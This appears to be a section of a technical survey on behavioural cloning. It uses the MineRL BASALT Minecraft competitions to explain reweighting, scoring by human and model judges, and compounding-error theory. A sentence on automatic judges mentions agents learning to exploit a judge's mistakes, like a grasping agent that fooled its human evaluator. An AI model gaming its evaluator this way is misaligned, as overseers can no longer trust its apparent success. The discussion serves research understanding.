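Competitors and researchers adjusted the basic method in fairly standard ways, most commonly by deleting the steps where the player did nothing. Amiranashvili and colleagues did this, as did the team obsidian, which came second in 2021, and Milani and colleagues in the example clone they released with their dataset. Idle steps are especially harmful to a clone without memory. When it does nothing, the screen usually stays the same, so the clone gets the same observation again and gives the same probability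 to doing nothing, and if it always takes its most probable action, it can stay idle indefinitely.

Another adjustment is to make rare actions count for more. Each action gets a weight w(a), larger for rarer actions, and the loss becomes

L_w(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ w(aᵢ) log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ).

This weighting changes what the clone learns as well as how fast it learns. The policy that minimises the weighted loss is proportional to w(a) · π_D(a | o), instead of matching the demonstrators' own policy, π_D(a | o). Suppose pouring has a weight of 100 and everything else a weight of 1. Where demonstrators pour on 1% of steps, the clone will pour on about 50%, which is probably welcome. But where they pour on 0.01% of steps, perhaps by accident, the clone will pour on about 1%. At twenty steps a second, that is an unwanted pour about every five seconds. Heavy weights amplify rare mistakes like this because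 the weight depends only on how common an action is, not on whether it was a good idea.

The 2022 team voggite combined reweighting with several other changes and finished third. VPT is large and slow to train, so the team ran it once over all the demonstrations, stored its internal summary of each moment (an embedding), and trained a small policy on those summaries, which allowed quick experiments. The team then weighted actions by how often they occurred.

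Voggite also added some knowledge by hand. The team identified trigger actions, which mark the end of one stage of a task and the start of another, and specified how the probabilities should change after each. For example, after pouring the water, the agent should climb down the mountain and find a good view. Once it has started building, it should be less likely to walk forward. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024), a thesis by a member of the team, credits the third place to identifying these triggers. However, the competition judged only the finished agent, so the ranking can't show how much came from the triggers and how much from the weights or the pretrained embeddings.

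A trigger works as a very small memory. It records that the agent has poured the water, information the 2021 baseline lacked. A more general solution is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Obsidian used one in 2021, and Shah and colleagues report that it let the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off, which often determined whether it succeeded. It also helped with swimming, where the agent has to repeat one action for many steps. This is only indirect evidence about memory in a plain clone, because Obsidian trained its agent with IQ-Learn, a more elaborate imitation method that also uses the agent's own practice in the game.

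Ending the episode is as rare as pouring, but here the danger is that the clone does it too early, because it can't be undone. A clone that gives it a probability of 0.1% at every step will end about 70% of its episodes within the first minute. Obsidian's agent tended to stop early, so the team let it end an episode only when the probability of doing so was above a threshold. This discards the small probabilities that would otherwise add up over a long episode.

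There are also simple ways to improve a clone without collecting more recordings. Amiranashvili and colleagues flipped images horizontally and swapped the left and right actions to match, which raised one clone's average score from 28.8 to 49.7. Changing brightness, contrast or sharpness brought no significant gain. A larger image-processing network also helped a great deal. Their best clone, which was also trained on extra recordings of people chopping trees, made a stone pickaxe in 82% of episodes but an iron one, the actual goal, in only about 1%.

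In both years, the overall winner used hand-written code instead of the clone for rare actions. KAIROS, the 2021 winner, removed everything except movement from the demonstrations, trained a clone only to navigate, and wrote code for jobs such as ending a cave search. GoUp, the 2022 winner, used a clone to move around and scripts for much of the building. Each team had its year's best score on MakeWaterfall by a wide margin. This suggests that cloning was good enough at getting to a suitable place, and that the few steps needed there were the hard part. But scripts work only for the parts of a task that somebody can specify, so they don't help much with hard-to-specify tasks in general.

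### Can a clone be better than its demonstrators?

A clone that reached the lowest possible loss would behave exactly like its demonstrators, so it would do the task exactly as well as they do. The loss contains no reason to do better. If it learned from several people, it would do about as well as their average. For a single decision this is simple to show. Let U(a) be how good action a is, and let the clone's policy be the average of K demonstrators' policies. Then

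Σₐ π(a) U(a) = (1/K) · Σₖ Σₐ πₖ(a) U(a),

which is the average of the K demonstrators' results, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

The demonstrators' recorded performance sets the ceiling for the clone, and it may be well below what they could have done. The BASALT instructions asked players to spend less than ten minutes building a house. A player may know that the roof looks dull and be able to say so, but the clone learns only from the recording of the player building it.

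In exceptional cases, a cloned policy can outperform all of its demonstrators. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in chess games between players rated up to 1,000, and it played at around 1,500. They used the ordinary cloning loss, and the improvement came from how they chose moves after training.

One can sample the clone's actions in proportion to p(a)^(1/τ), where p(a) is the probability the clone assigns to action a and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, this leaves the clone's probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely action approaches 1. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of four different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect clone also finds the best move 60% of the time at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.5 it finds it 90% of the time,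 since 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.9.

Concentrating on the most common move works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes because the players agree on the right moves but make different errors. It can also combine the strengths of specialists. If some players are strong in openings and others in endgames, and their errors elsewhere are scattered, the most common move may be good in both phases.

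The vote only helps if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, a model sampled at a low temperature will make it almost every time. Variety in the data matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform its demonstrators in the same way.

There is evidence that a low temperature can do harm in Minecraft. Amiranashvili and colleagues found that a clone performed much worse when it always took the most probable action than when it sampled at τ = 1. A likely reason is that a chess move is a whole decision, while a Minecraft action covers a twentieth of a second. A player who has reached a good place for a waterfall might look around for about five seconds before pouring. The probability of pouring on any given step is then only about 1%, so the most probable action is always to keep looking.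 At τ = 0.5, the clone's average wait before pouring would rise from five seconds to about eight minutes, which is longer than the task's five-minute limit.

So a clone can beat its demonstrators when each recorded action is a complete choice, the best choice is also the most common one, and people's errors differ. Parts of BASALT may meet these conditions. Players rarely misplace a block in the same way, so a clone that could choose the most common placement for each block would probably make fewer mistakes than a typical player. But it could only choose from what the players did, and in BuildVillageHouse it would tend to produce the most ordinary house.

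## How a clone is scored when there is no reward function

The cloning loss is a poor guide to how well a clone does its task, so someone has to watch it play. In BASALT, people compare videos of agents, and a rating system similar to the one used in chess turns their choices into a ranking.

### From two videos to a rating

The organisers run every agent in a fixed set of worlds reserved for testing. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so agents given the same seed start in the same place with the same surroundings. Milani and colleagues list eleven test seeds for each task.

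A judge reads the task description and watches side-by-side videos of two agents attempting the task from the same seed. Using the same seed stops an agent from winning just because it started next to a cave. The judge then picks the agent that did better or calls it a draw. In 2022, judges also had to explain their choice in at least 100 characters and answer more specific questions, such as which player chose a better location for its waterfall. The organisers designed their software to show judges the pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings.

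Evaluating clones by comparison is slow and expensive. The 2022 evaluation produced 3,049 usable comparisons, which took about five minutes each. It cost $14,849, or just under $5 per comparison. A developer therefore can't repeat the evaluation after every change to a clone.

The rating system, TrueSkill, keeps two numbers for each agent on each task: an estimate of its skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. Ignoring draws, when agent A beats agent B, A's rating becomes

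μ_A + (σ_A² / c) · φ(t)/Φ(t),

where c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B² and t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c.

Here β sets how much an agent's performance varies from match to match, φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. B's rating falls by the same formula, with σ_B² in place of σ_A² in front.

With TrueSkill's usual settings, a new agent starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. If a clone loses its first match to another new agent, the winner's rating rises to 29.2, the clone's falls to 20.8, and σ drops to 7.2 for both. If the clone also loses the rematch, each rating moves only 1.8 points further, because the winner was already rated higher. If the clone wins the rematch instead, each rating moves back by 5.7 points. A draw would bring the two ratings closer together.

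Each comparison changes the ratings less as σ shrinks. In 2021, Shah and colleagues collected thousands of comparisons and stopped when the ranking was reasonably stable, with σ typically around 0.7. At that point, with the usual settings, if one agent beat another with the same rating, each rating would move by less than 0.1.

### What a normalised score means

To choose an overall winner, the organisers had to combine ratings from four tasks. They converted each rating x into

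(x − m) / max(s, 1),

where m is the average rating on that task and s is the standard deviation of the ratings across agents. They then compared agents on their average over the four tasks.

A score of zero therefore means that the agent was average among those compared. The score does not measure how often the agent succeeded. Even if every agent failed to build a house, the least bad attempt would score above zero. The score also depends on which other agents were entered, so Shah and colleagues warn against comparing scores across years.

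The rule that the divisor must be at least 1 decided who won in 2021. Ratings on BuildVillageHouse were almost identical that year, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, far smaller than the uncertainty in any one agent's rating. Dividing by 0.09 would have magnified differences that were probably noise. Recalculating the published scores without the minimum puts the team obsidian first and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth.

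### The two leaderboards

These are the 2021 scores for the top three teams, the organisers' clone and the lowest-ranked team.

| 2021 | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Clone | PA-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 | −0.76 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 | −0.79 |
| BuildVillageHouse | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
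| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 | −0.49 |

Seven of the ten teams finished above the clone, but most of those gaps are small. If each task rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the average over four tasks has an uncertainty of about 0.35. Only the top three teams differ from the clone by more than that. Shah and colleagues think rerunning the evaluation could plausibly reorder those three.

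The 2021 leaderboard had no human players, so it can't show how far the clone was from doing the tasks well. In 2022, the organisers added an agent that acts at random and two human experts, who both co-wrote the dataset paper.

| 2022 | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Clone | KABasalt | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.57 | −1.80 |
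| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.41 | −1.14 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.38 | −1.35 |

Eight of the eleven teams listed for 2022 beat the clone. According to the summary in Milani and colleagues' retrospective, ten teams beat the baselines in 2021 and eleven in 2022, but those are the total numbers of teams on the two leaderboards. Based on the per-team scores, the counts are seven for 2021 and eight for 2022.

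The drop in the clone's average from −0.21 to −0.32 doesn't mean the 2022 clone was worse, because the zero point moved. Judging by how the scores add up, zero in 2022 was the average of all 17 rated agents, including the humans. The humans scored so highly that the other 15 agents must average about −0.31, or −0.23 without the random agent. The 2022 clone was therefore only slightly below the average trained agent.

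The gap between the teams' agents and the humans is much larger than the differences between most teams. On a scale where the random agent scores 0% and the average of the two humans is 100%, the clone scores 28% and GoUp scores 57%. These percentages reflect how strongly judges favoured one agent over another, so they don't mean that the clone completed 28% of the work.

### How the winners combined learning with scripts

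Both winners used a clone to move around and hand-written code for much of the rest. KAIROS organised its 2021 agent as a state machine, a program that switches between a fixed set of behaviours when certain conditions hold. A neural network classified the screen image into one of twelve classes, such as images containing a cave, a mountain or animals. The team trained this network on about 82,000 hand-labelled images. Another component estimated the agent's position from its actions and Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second.

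In FindCave, a script ended the episode once the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. The team used scripts for behaviours that it could not get the agent to learn directly from the data.

The GoUp team noticed in 2022 that all four tasks follow the same pattern, in which the agent walks around, looks for a target and does something there. The team trained its walking policy on the FindCave demonstrations, starting from the pretrained VPT model. To find the targets, it labelled thousands of images from the demonstrations and trained separate networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. To build a house, the agent first found flat ground and levelled it further if necessary. It then ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, using straight lines in the image to stay aligned.

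These designs did very well on particular tasks. KAIROS owed its first place to a score of 2.81 on MakeWaterfall. On the other three tasks, it averaged −0.05, while the clone averaged −0.14. GoUp scored 1.11 on BuildVillageHouse, where the next best team scored 0.04.

Judges see only the videos, so an agent gets the same credit for a house whether it learned to build one or a programmer wrote down the steps. Shah and colleagues intended this, because they counted any method of solving the tasks as progress. But the gap between the clone and the winner then partly reflects how much work the winning team put into labelling and programming, so the ranking doesn't show whether one learning method is better than another.

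The scripts also show that parts of these tasks are easier to specify than they first appear. A programmer can write a procedure that builds a passable house, even though nobody has written a formula for a house that suits its village. A passable house is enough to win when most competing agents build nothing recognisable, but it would be much less impressive against agents that could build a house in the village's style.

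Milani and colleagues acknowledge that competitions of this kind usually leave a way to place high without meaningfully following their intent. Banning scripts would have required the organizers to police the line between allowed and forbidden methods, so they instead offered extra prizes for interesting research. One of these prizes went to KAIROS's 2022 entry, which learned partly from human preferences and scored slightly below the clone.

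KAIROS's 2021 entry also won that year's prize for the most human-like behaviour. Judges for that prize compared videos in the same way but answered a different question. So judges can find an agent human-like even when scripts control much of what it does.

### How reliable are the judges?

In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, so most comparisons gave little information about which agent was better. In 2022, they called far fewer draws.

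| Task | Comparisons in 2022 | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 27.8% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 30.8% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44.2% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 43.8% |

Better agents may explain some of the drop, but the judges also changed. The organisers replaced a small group of hired contractors with 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had to have a strong record on the site and pass a short Minecraft quiz. The organisers read their written explanations and threw out 417 low-quality answers. Milani and colleagues say the change of platform may account for the difference in draws.

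The 2022 comparisons also included two humans who could do the tasks and a random agent that couldn't. Judges can easily tell the humans and the random agent from a typical clone, so adding them would lower the draw rate even if the judges and the other agents had stayed the same. Because so much changed at once, the two draw rates don't show how much the agents improved.

A low draw rate shows only that the judges were willing to choose, not that they were right or even that they agreed with each other. Some draws are sensible. If both agents wander around a village for five minutes and never place a fence, a judge has no good reason to prefer either.

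A separate problem in 2021 was that the public leaderboard competitors could follow during the competition was based on too few comparisons to be reliable. The final ranking was completely different. A team that used the leaderboard to decide whether its latest clone was an improvement would have been relying mostly on noise.

The more specific questions in 2022 separate successes that the overall choice combines. On MakeWaterfall, judges said whether each player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with a view of it. They also compared the players on efficiency of movement, location, the quality of the picture and how human-like they seemed. GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the humans but did much worse on everything else. It still had the best overall score of any team on this task, probably because many of its opponents had not made a waterfall.

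The answers for FindCave indicate that GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but struggled to find the caves themselves. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the bottleneck. A developer can use this to decide what to fix, but couldn't work it out from a score of 0.31 alone.

None of these questions alone could replace the overall judgment. Judges also said whether each player had harmed the village, and the random agent can do well on that question because it achieves so little. Milani and colleagues recommend using the random agent to check the judges' answers, since it should do poorly on every question except the one about harm.

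### Fixed success criteria

Scoring agents with a checklist takes less work than comparing them. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one for the BASALT tasks in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, with the eleven test seeds and the recorded episodes of earlier competition entries. An agent passed FindCave if it entered a cave or ravine, and MakeWaterfall if it placed the water and the waterfall was in view in the final frame.

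These criteria give a success rate that is easy to interpret and doesn't change when another team enters. A researcher can also score a new agent without finding opponents for it.

However, the criteria leave out the parts that made the tasks hard to specify. A puddle running down a dull slope passes MakeWaterfall just as a waterfall in a beautiful valley does, as long as it appears in the last frame. The criteria omit the word "beautiful" and don't reward a good choice of viewpoint. This is acceptable for testing whether an agent can make a waterfall at all, but a developer who used the criteria to choose between clones could pick one that takes worse pictures.

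A pass-or-fail score also doesn't record differences between failures. The 2022 clone and UniTeam's agent both had a success rate of zero on three of the four tasks under these criteria, although human judges had rated them differently. Most clones on these tasks are weak, and comparisons are better at showing which weak agent is closer to success.

Eleven attempts per task is also very few. An agent that passes four of them has a success rate of 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 65%. More seeds would narrow the interval but would require running and checking more episodes.

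### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can score the videos in place of a person. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2025), a Minecraft benchmark, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for this. The model first writes criteria for the task under six headings, including task progress, and then scores frames sampled from the agent's video against those criteria. Scoring without task-specific criteria worked less well.

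Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between an automatic judge and human ratings. In a test on 30 samples, the judge was also 8.1 times as cost-effective as people. These results are encouraging for BASALT, since the game is the same and many of the tasks are open-ended.

But agreement depends heavily on which videos the judges compare. Almost any judge can tell an expert from an agent that spins around at random. Two mediocre clones are much harder to tell apart, and developers need to do this when deciding whether a change helped. Judges who see only sampled frames can also miss short events, such as an agent hitting a villager between two samples.

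Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, came closer to the BASALT procedure, but for robots. Their model watches two robots do the same task from the same starting arrangement. It writes a description of each video, covering things such as smoothness, progress and contact with objects, and then compares the descriptions. The probability that policy i beats policy j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

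where θ is a policy's estimated quality. Fitting these qualities to all the choices produces a ranking, much as TrueSkill does.

Wang and colleagues report that this judge agrees with human preferences and detects differences that success rates miss. It can detect them partly because it can rank one success, or one failure, above another. But it has to choose a winner every time, so it can't record a tie. Writing descriptions first also means that the comparison can't account for anything a description leaves out, such as whether the roof matches the neighbouring houses in a task like BuildVillageHouse.

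Results from *RoboJudge*, published in October 2026, are more mixed. It tested judges on robot videos made by video-generation models, so its figures may not carry over to recordings of real agents. Before any training for this job, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.733 with human ratings on one scale, and the best correlation on the other scale, physical adherence, was 0.611. The judges often missed inconsistencies in objects and their interactions, and some marked a task as complete when the final state was wrong.

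Relying on how things look at the end would be a serious mistake when judging MakeWaterfall. If an agent found a natural waterfall and ended the episode in front of it, the final frame would look right, and a model that made this mistake would give the agent credit even though the agent never poured any water.

In the *RoboJudge* experiments, supervised fine-tuning of a small judge model raised its overall correlation with human ratings from 0.401 to 0.700. For BASALT, the 2022 evaluations could supply training examples, and Milani and colleagues released them partly for that purpose. But people would still have to check the judge on new agents, whose successes and failures may look unlike anything in the 2022 videos.

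An automatic judge is also cheap enough to use during training, and Zheng and colleagues designed their software to allow this. The judge then becomes a reward function, and the agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the grasping agent did with its human evaluator. Milani and colleagues recommend automatic judges for quick feedback during development and human judges for the final evaluation.

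## Why small errors grow once the clone leaves familiar situations

Judges can rate a clone's play poorly even when it predicts its demonstrators' actions very accurately, partly because it faces different situations in play than in training. The training data consists of recordings, so it shows only situations the demonstrators reached. During play, the clone's own actions affect what it sees next.

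Suppose a clone is climbing a mountain to build a waterfall, steps too close to an edge and falls into a ravine. Few recordings show the inside of a ravine, so the clone is more likely to make another mistake there, which may take it somewhere even less familiar. This growth in total error is called compounding error. It results from policy-induced shift, a change in situations caused by the clone's own mistakes. Situations can also become unfamiliar through external shift, when the world itself changes, for example after a game update. More accurate copying doesn't prevent external shift.

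### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that under policy-induced shift, the bound on the clone's extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. To see why, suppose each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for a wasted step and 0 for a useful one. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the steps of a demonstrated episode.

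If the clone and the demonstrator start in the same state and face the same random events, they pass through the same states as long as they choose the same actions.

1. The probability that they first part at step t is at most the clone's error rate at that step, εₜ.
2. Adding this up over the episode, the probability that they ever part is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε.
3. Once they have parted, the clone may pay the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

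Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

Step 3 is very pessimistic, but nothing in the training data rules it out. The error rate ε is measured only in situations that demonstrators reached, so it doesn't measure how the clone behaves elsewhere.

Some problems really are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The expected number of wrong predictions in use is

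T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

A model that copies its last output follows this formula. Suppose the right output is always 0, and at each step the model has a 0.1% chance of switching between 0 and 1 and otherwise repeats the previous output. In training, the previous output is always correct, so the model is wrong 0.1% of the time. In use, a single switch makes every later output wrong until the model happens to switch back. Over 1,680 steps, the model on average switches fewer than twice but gives about 599 wrong outputs.

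### One mistake in a thousand

Take a MakeWaterfall episode of average length, 1,680 steps, and suppose a clone makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of them. The probability that it gets through the whole episode without one is

0.999^1,680 ≈ 0.19.

If the clone never recovers from its first mistake, it loses every step from then on, which comes to about 870 steps on average. (The classical bound, T²ε, gives 2,822, which is more steps than the episode contains. So at this length the bound is true but useless.)

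If the clone instead needs 20 steps to recover from each mistake, it loses about 1,680 × 0.001 × 20 ≈ 34 steps.

The table repeats the calculation for the average demonstration of each BASALT task, with the same error rate.

| Task | Steps | Episodes with no mistake | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost if recovery takes 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1,200 | 30% | 502 (42%) | 24 (2%) |
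| MakeWaterfall | 1,680 | 19% | 867 (52%) | 34 (2%) |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,380 | 9% | 1,473 (62%) | 48 (2%) |
| BuildVillageHouse | 7,820 | 0.04% | 6,821 (87%) | 156 (2%) |

A clone that can recover from its errors loses 2% of every task, regardless of length. If it can't recover, it loses a larger share of longer tasks, including almost all of the house task.

A clone's ability to recover from mistakes matters at least as much as how accurately it copies. Halving the error rate of a clone that can't recover reduces its loss on MakeWaterfall from about 870 steps to about 540. Reducing the loss to 34 steps would require about 40 times fewer mistakes.

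The 0.1% error rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured this rate for the BASALT clones. A clone's actions would differ from a player's far more often than that, because players are unpredictable, but most differences are harmless, such as turning left a moment later. The classical bound counts every difference as an error, which is another reason it tends to overstate the damage.

### Who has to be able to recover?

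Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that takes recovery into account. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε.

With u = 20, this gives the same 34 steps as the worked example. The value of u depends on the task and the mistake. A player who misplaces a block can break it and carry on. But a player can't undo ending the episode too early, so u may then be as large as the number of steps left.

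In this formula, however, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, including the ravine. Behavioural cloning only reduces the error rate in the demonstrators' situations. A skilled player may climb out of any ravine in a few seconds, which makes u small, but the clone can still be stuck there for the rest of the episode because no recording shows the way out. The worked example assumed that the clone had learned to recover. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, supplies the missing examples by having the demonstrator label situations that the clone has reached.

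### Conditions under which longer episodes do no extra harm

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain cloning can suit long tasks better than the quadratic bound had led many researchers to believe for over a decade.

The worked example kept the error rate at 0.1% however long the episode was. But longer demonstrations contain more actions to learn from, so a clone trained on them might make fewer mistakes per step. The older analysis could not use this because it assumed that training minimises the number of wrong actions, and the resulting guarantee on ε depends on the number of demonstrated episodes but doesn't improve with their length. Multiplying by T then makes the total worse for longer episodes.

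Foster and colleagues analysed the loss that people use in practice, the negative log-likelihood. Summed over an episode, it measures how likely the clone is to choose every one of the demonstrator's actions, so minimising it fits whole episodes instead of separate steps. This let them bound the probability that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in an episode without adding up T separate probabilities.

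The proof also uses the fact that the clone and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation, the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. So a guarantee on this probability for episodes in which the demonstrator acts also holds for episodes in which the clone acts.

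For such a demonstrator, the result is

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes, R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The horizon T doesn't appear. For instance, with 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, the clone loses at most 14% of the maximum reward, whether episodes last a hundred steps or ten thousand. (Neural networks represent vastly more than a million policies, so nobody should read the 14% as a forecast for a real clone.)

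The guarantee depends on several conditions, and BASALT fails at least two of them.

The total reward has to stay bounded as episodes get longer, as it does in a task with a single pass or fail at the end. If each of the T steps can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than growing with T².

The same network also has to choose the actions at every step, as in nearly every clone. If each step has its own policy, the policies can't share what they learn, and the extra factor of T returns.

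The set of candidate policies has to include the demonstrator's own. The 2021 BASALT clones had no memory, so no amount of training could make them match a player who remembers having just poured the water. When no candidate matches the demonstrator, whether the remaining error grows with the horizon depends on how one measures the mismatch. If one measures it by the share of wrong actions, as in the classical bound, the error can again grow with the horizon.

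Finally, real players don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues have a second theorem that covers this case, but it is weaker. The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that consults the demonstrator during training.

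Researchers tested the theory by training clones on episodes of different lengths. The demonstrators were neural networks, and each clone had the same design as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. The rewards were scaled so that longer episodes didn't earn more reward. In Walker2d, where a stick figure must walk to the right, the clone's shortfall didn't depend on episode length. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

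The results were different for a small language task, in which a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The shortfall grew as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, since the demonstrator needed a more complex network to handle longer sequences. Walking for twice as long, by contrast, requires no new skill. Building a house is probably more like closing brackets, because the later stages depend on what the player did earlier.

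### Exponential growth in a stable system

Errors can grow much faster in some tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a robot's motor. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look easy to control.

The systems studied are stable, so the effect of a small push fades by itself. They also remain stable under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator's actions change smoothly with the state of the system. Even so, small copying errors can grow, because the clone responds to its own errors and a wrong response can make them bigger.

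The proof centres on two systems, each with two coordinates, that produce identical demonstrations. The first coordinate stays at zero throughout the demonstrations, so they show how the demonstrator handles the second coordinate but not how it would correct an error in the first. Another part of the task then gives the clone a small error x in the first coordinate.

Suppose the clone copies the demonstrator's handling of the second coordinate and responds to x with an action of a times x. With one choice of settings, each step multiplies the error by

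- 1.4 + a in the first system
- a − 0.9 in the second system.

The demonstrator in the first system would use a = −1.4, and the one in the second would use a = 0.9. Each value removes the error in its own system in one step. The clone cannot tell which system it is in. If it uses −1.4 in the second system, the error more than doubles at every step and keeps changing sign. The safest compromise is a = −0.25, but the error still grows by 15% per step in both systems. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

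Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would have been safe. In the first system, the second coordinate pulls x back towards zero. But the demonstrator's visible actions cancel that pull, and the clone copies them. So the clone can't be guaranteed both to imitate the demonstrations and to keep the system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. For a family of problems built this way, the extra cost in the worst case is at least proportional to

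1.05^T × (prediction error on the demonstrations),

up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps. The theorem covers every learning algorithm that uses only recordings, so changing the loss is no help. It does restrict the policy, which must respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same randomness everywhere. Policies outside these limits, including those that use action chunking, can escape this particular trap.

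The problem can be even worse in systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed such systems in which errors grow exponentially under any method of learning from recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces. They also showed that plain cloning can avoid this growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough to show how the demonstrator responds in every relevant direction.

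In their simulation of the stable system, the clone's loss on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its errors in use grew, so the version with the lowest loss would have been a bad choice. Random actions did better over long episodes than any of the learned policies. They caused larger errors at first, but the system's stability kept those errors from building up.

### How both results can be true

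Foster and colleagues found that error does not grow with the horizon, while Simchowitz and colleagues found that it grows exponentially. These results are compatible because the two groups count errors differently.

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues requires the clone to choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator most of the time. That is realistic when the action is a key press or a word, but not when it is a real number. If the demonstrator steers 12.347 degrees and the clone steers 12.346, the error is tiny, but the clone has still chosen a different action. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows, while the mismatch rate stays at 100%. The bound still holds in that case, but it guarantees nothing, so the small errors can still grow.

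Exponential growth doesn't happen in every continuous task either. Walker2d has continuous actions, and its clones got no worse with longer episodes. The theorem concerns the hardest problems in a specially built family, so it shows that good predictions and a stable system aren't enough to guarantee good behaviour. How often real tasks resemble that family is an empirical question, but there is some evidence that ordinary robot tasks have at least a milder version of the problem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that reduced compounding error was one of several reasons action chunking helps.

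*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. This connects the two-coordinate example to the ravine. In both cases the demonstrator could have recovered easily, but the clone fails because the recordings contain no examples of recovery.

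Minecraft falls in between. Key presses are discrete, and so were the 2021 baseline's camera movements, so a clone can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that errors from rounding continuous movements can also compound. This probably matters less in Minecraft, where the blocks are large and a slightly wrong aim usually still hits the same one. Falling into ravines and losing track of what has already happened seem like bigger dangers.

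### When the world changes

All the results so far compare the clone with the demonstrator in the same world the demonstrations came from, so they don't cover external shift. A game update might change how water flows, or a robot might move to a kitchen with a more slippery floor. A user might ask for something no demonstrator ever did, such as a house made entirely of ice. A language model has the same problem when a question is unlike anything in its demonstrations.

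More demonstrations of the old kind can reduce policy-induced shift, and in the limit they eliminate it, because a clone that always acted as the demonstrator would never leave familiar situations. External shift would remain even then. If two policies behave identically in deserts but differently in snow, a million more desert recordings would not show which one the demonstrator was following. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if the demonstrator visits entirely different situations in the new environment, even infinite data from the old one can't determine the right actions.

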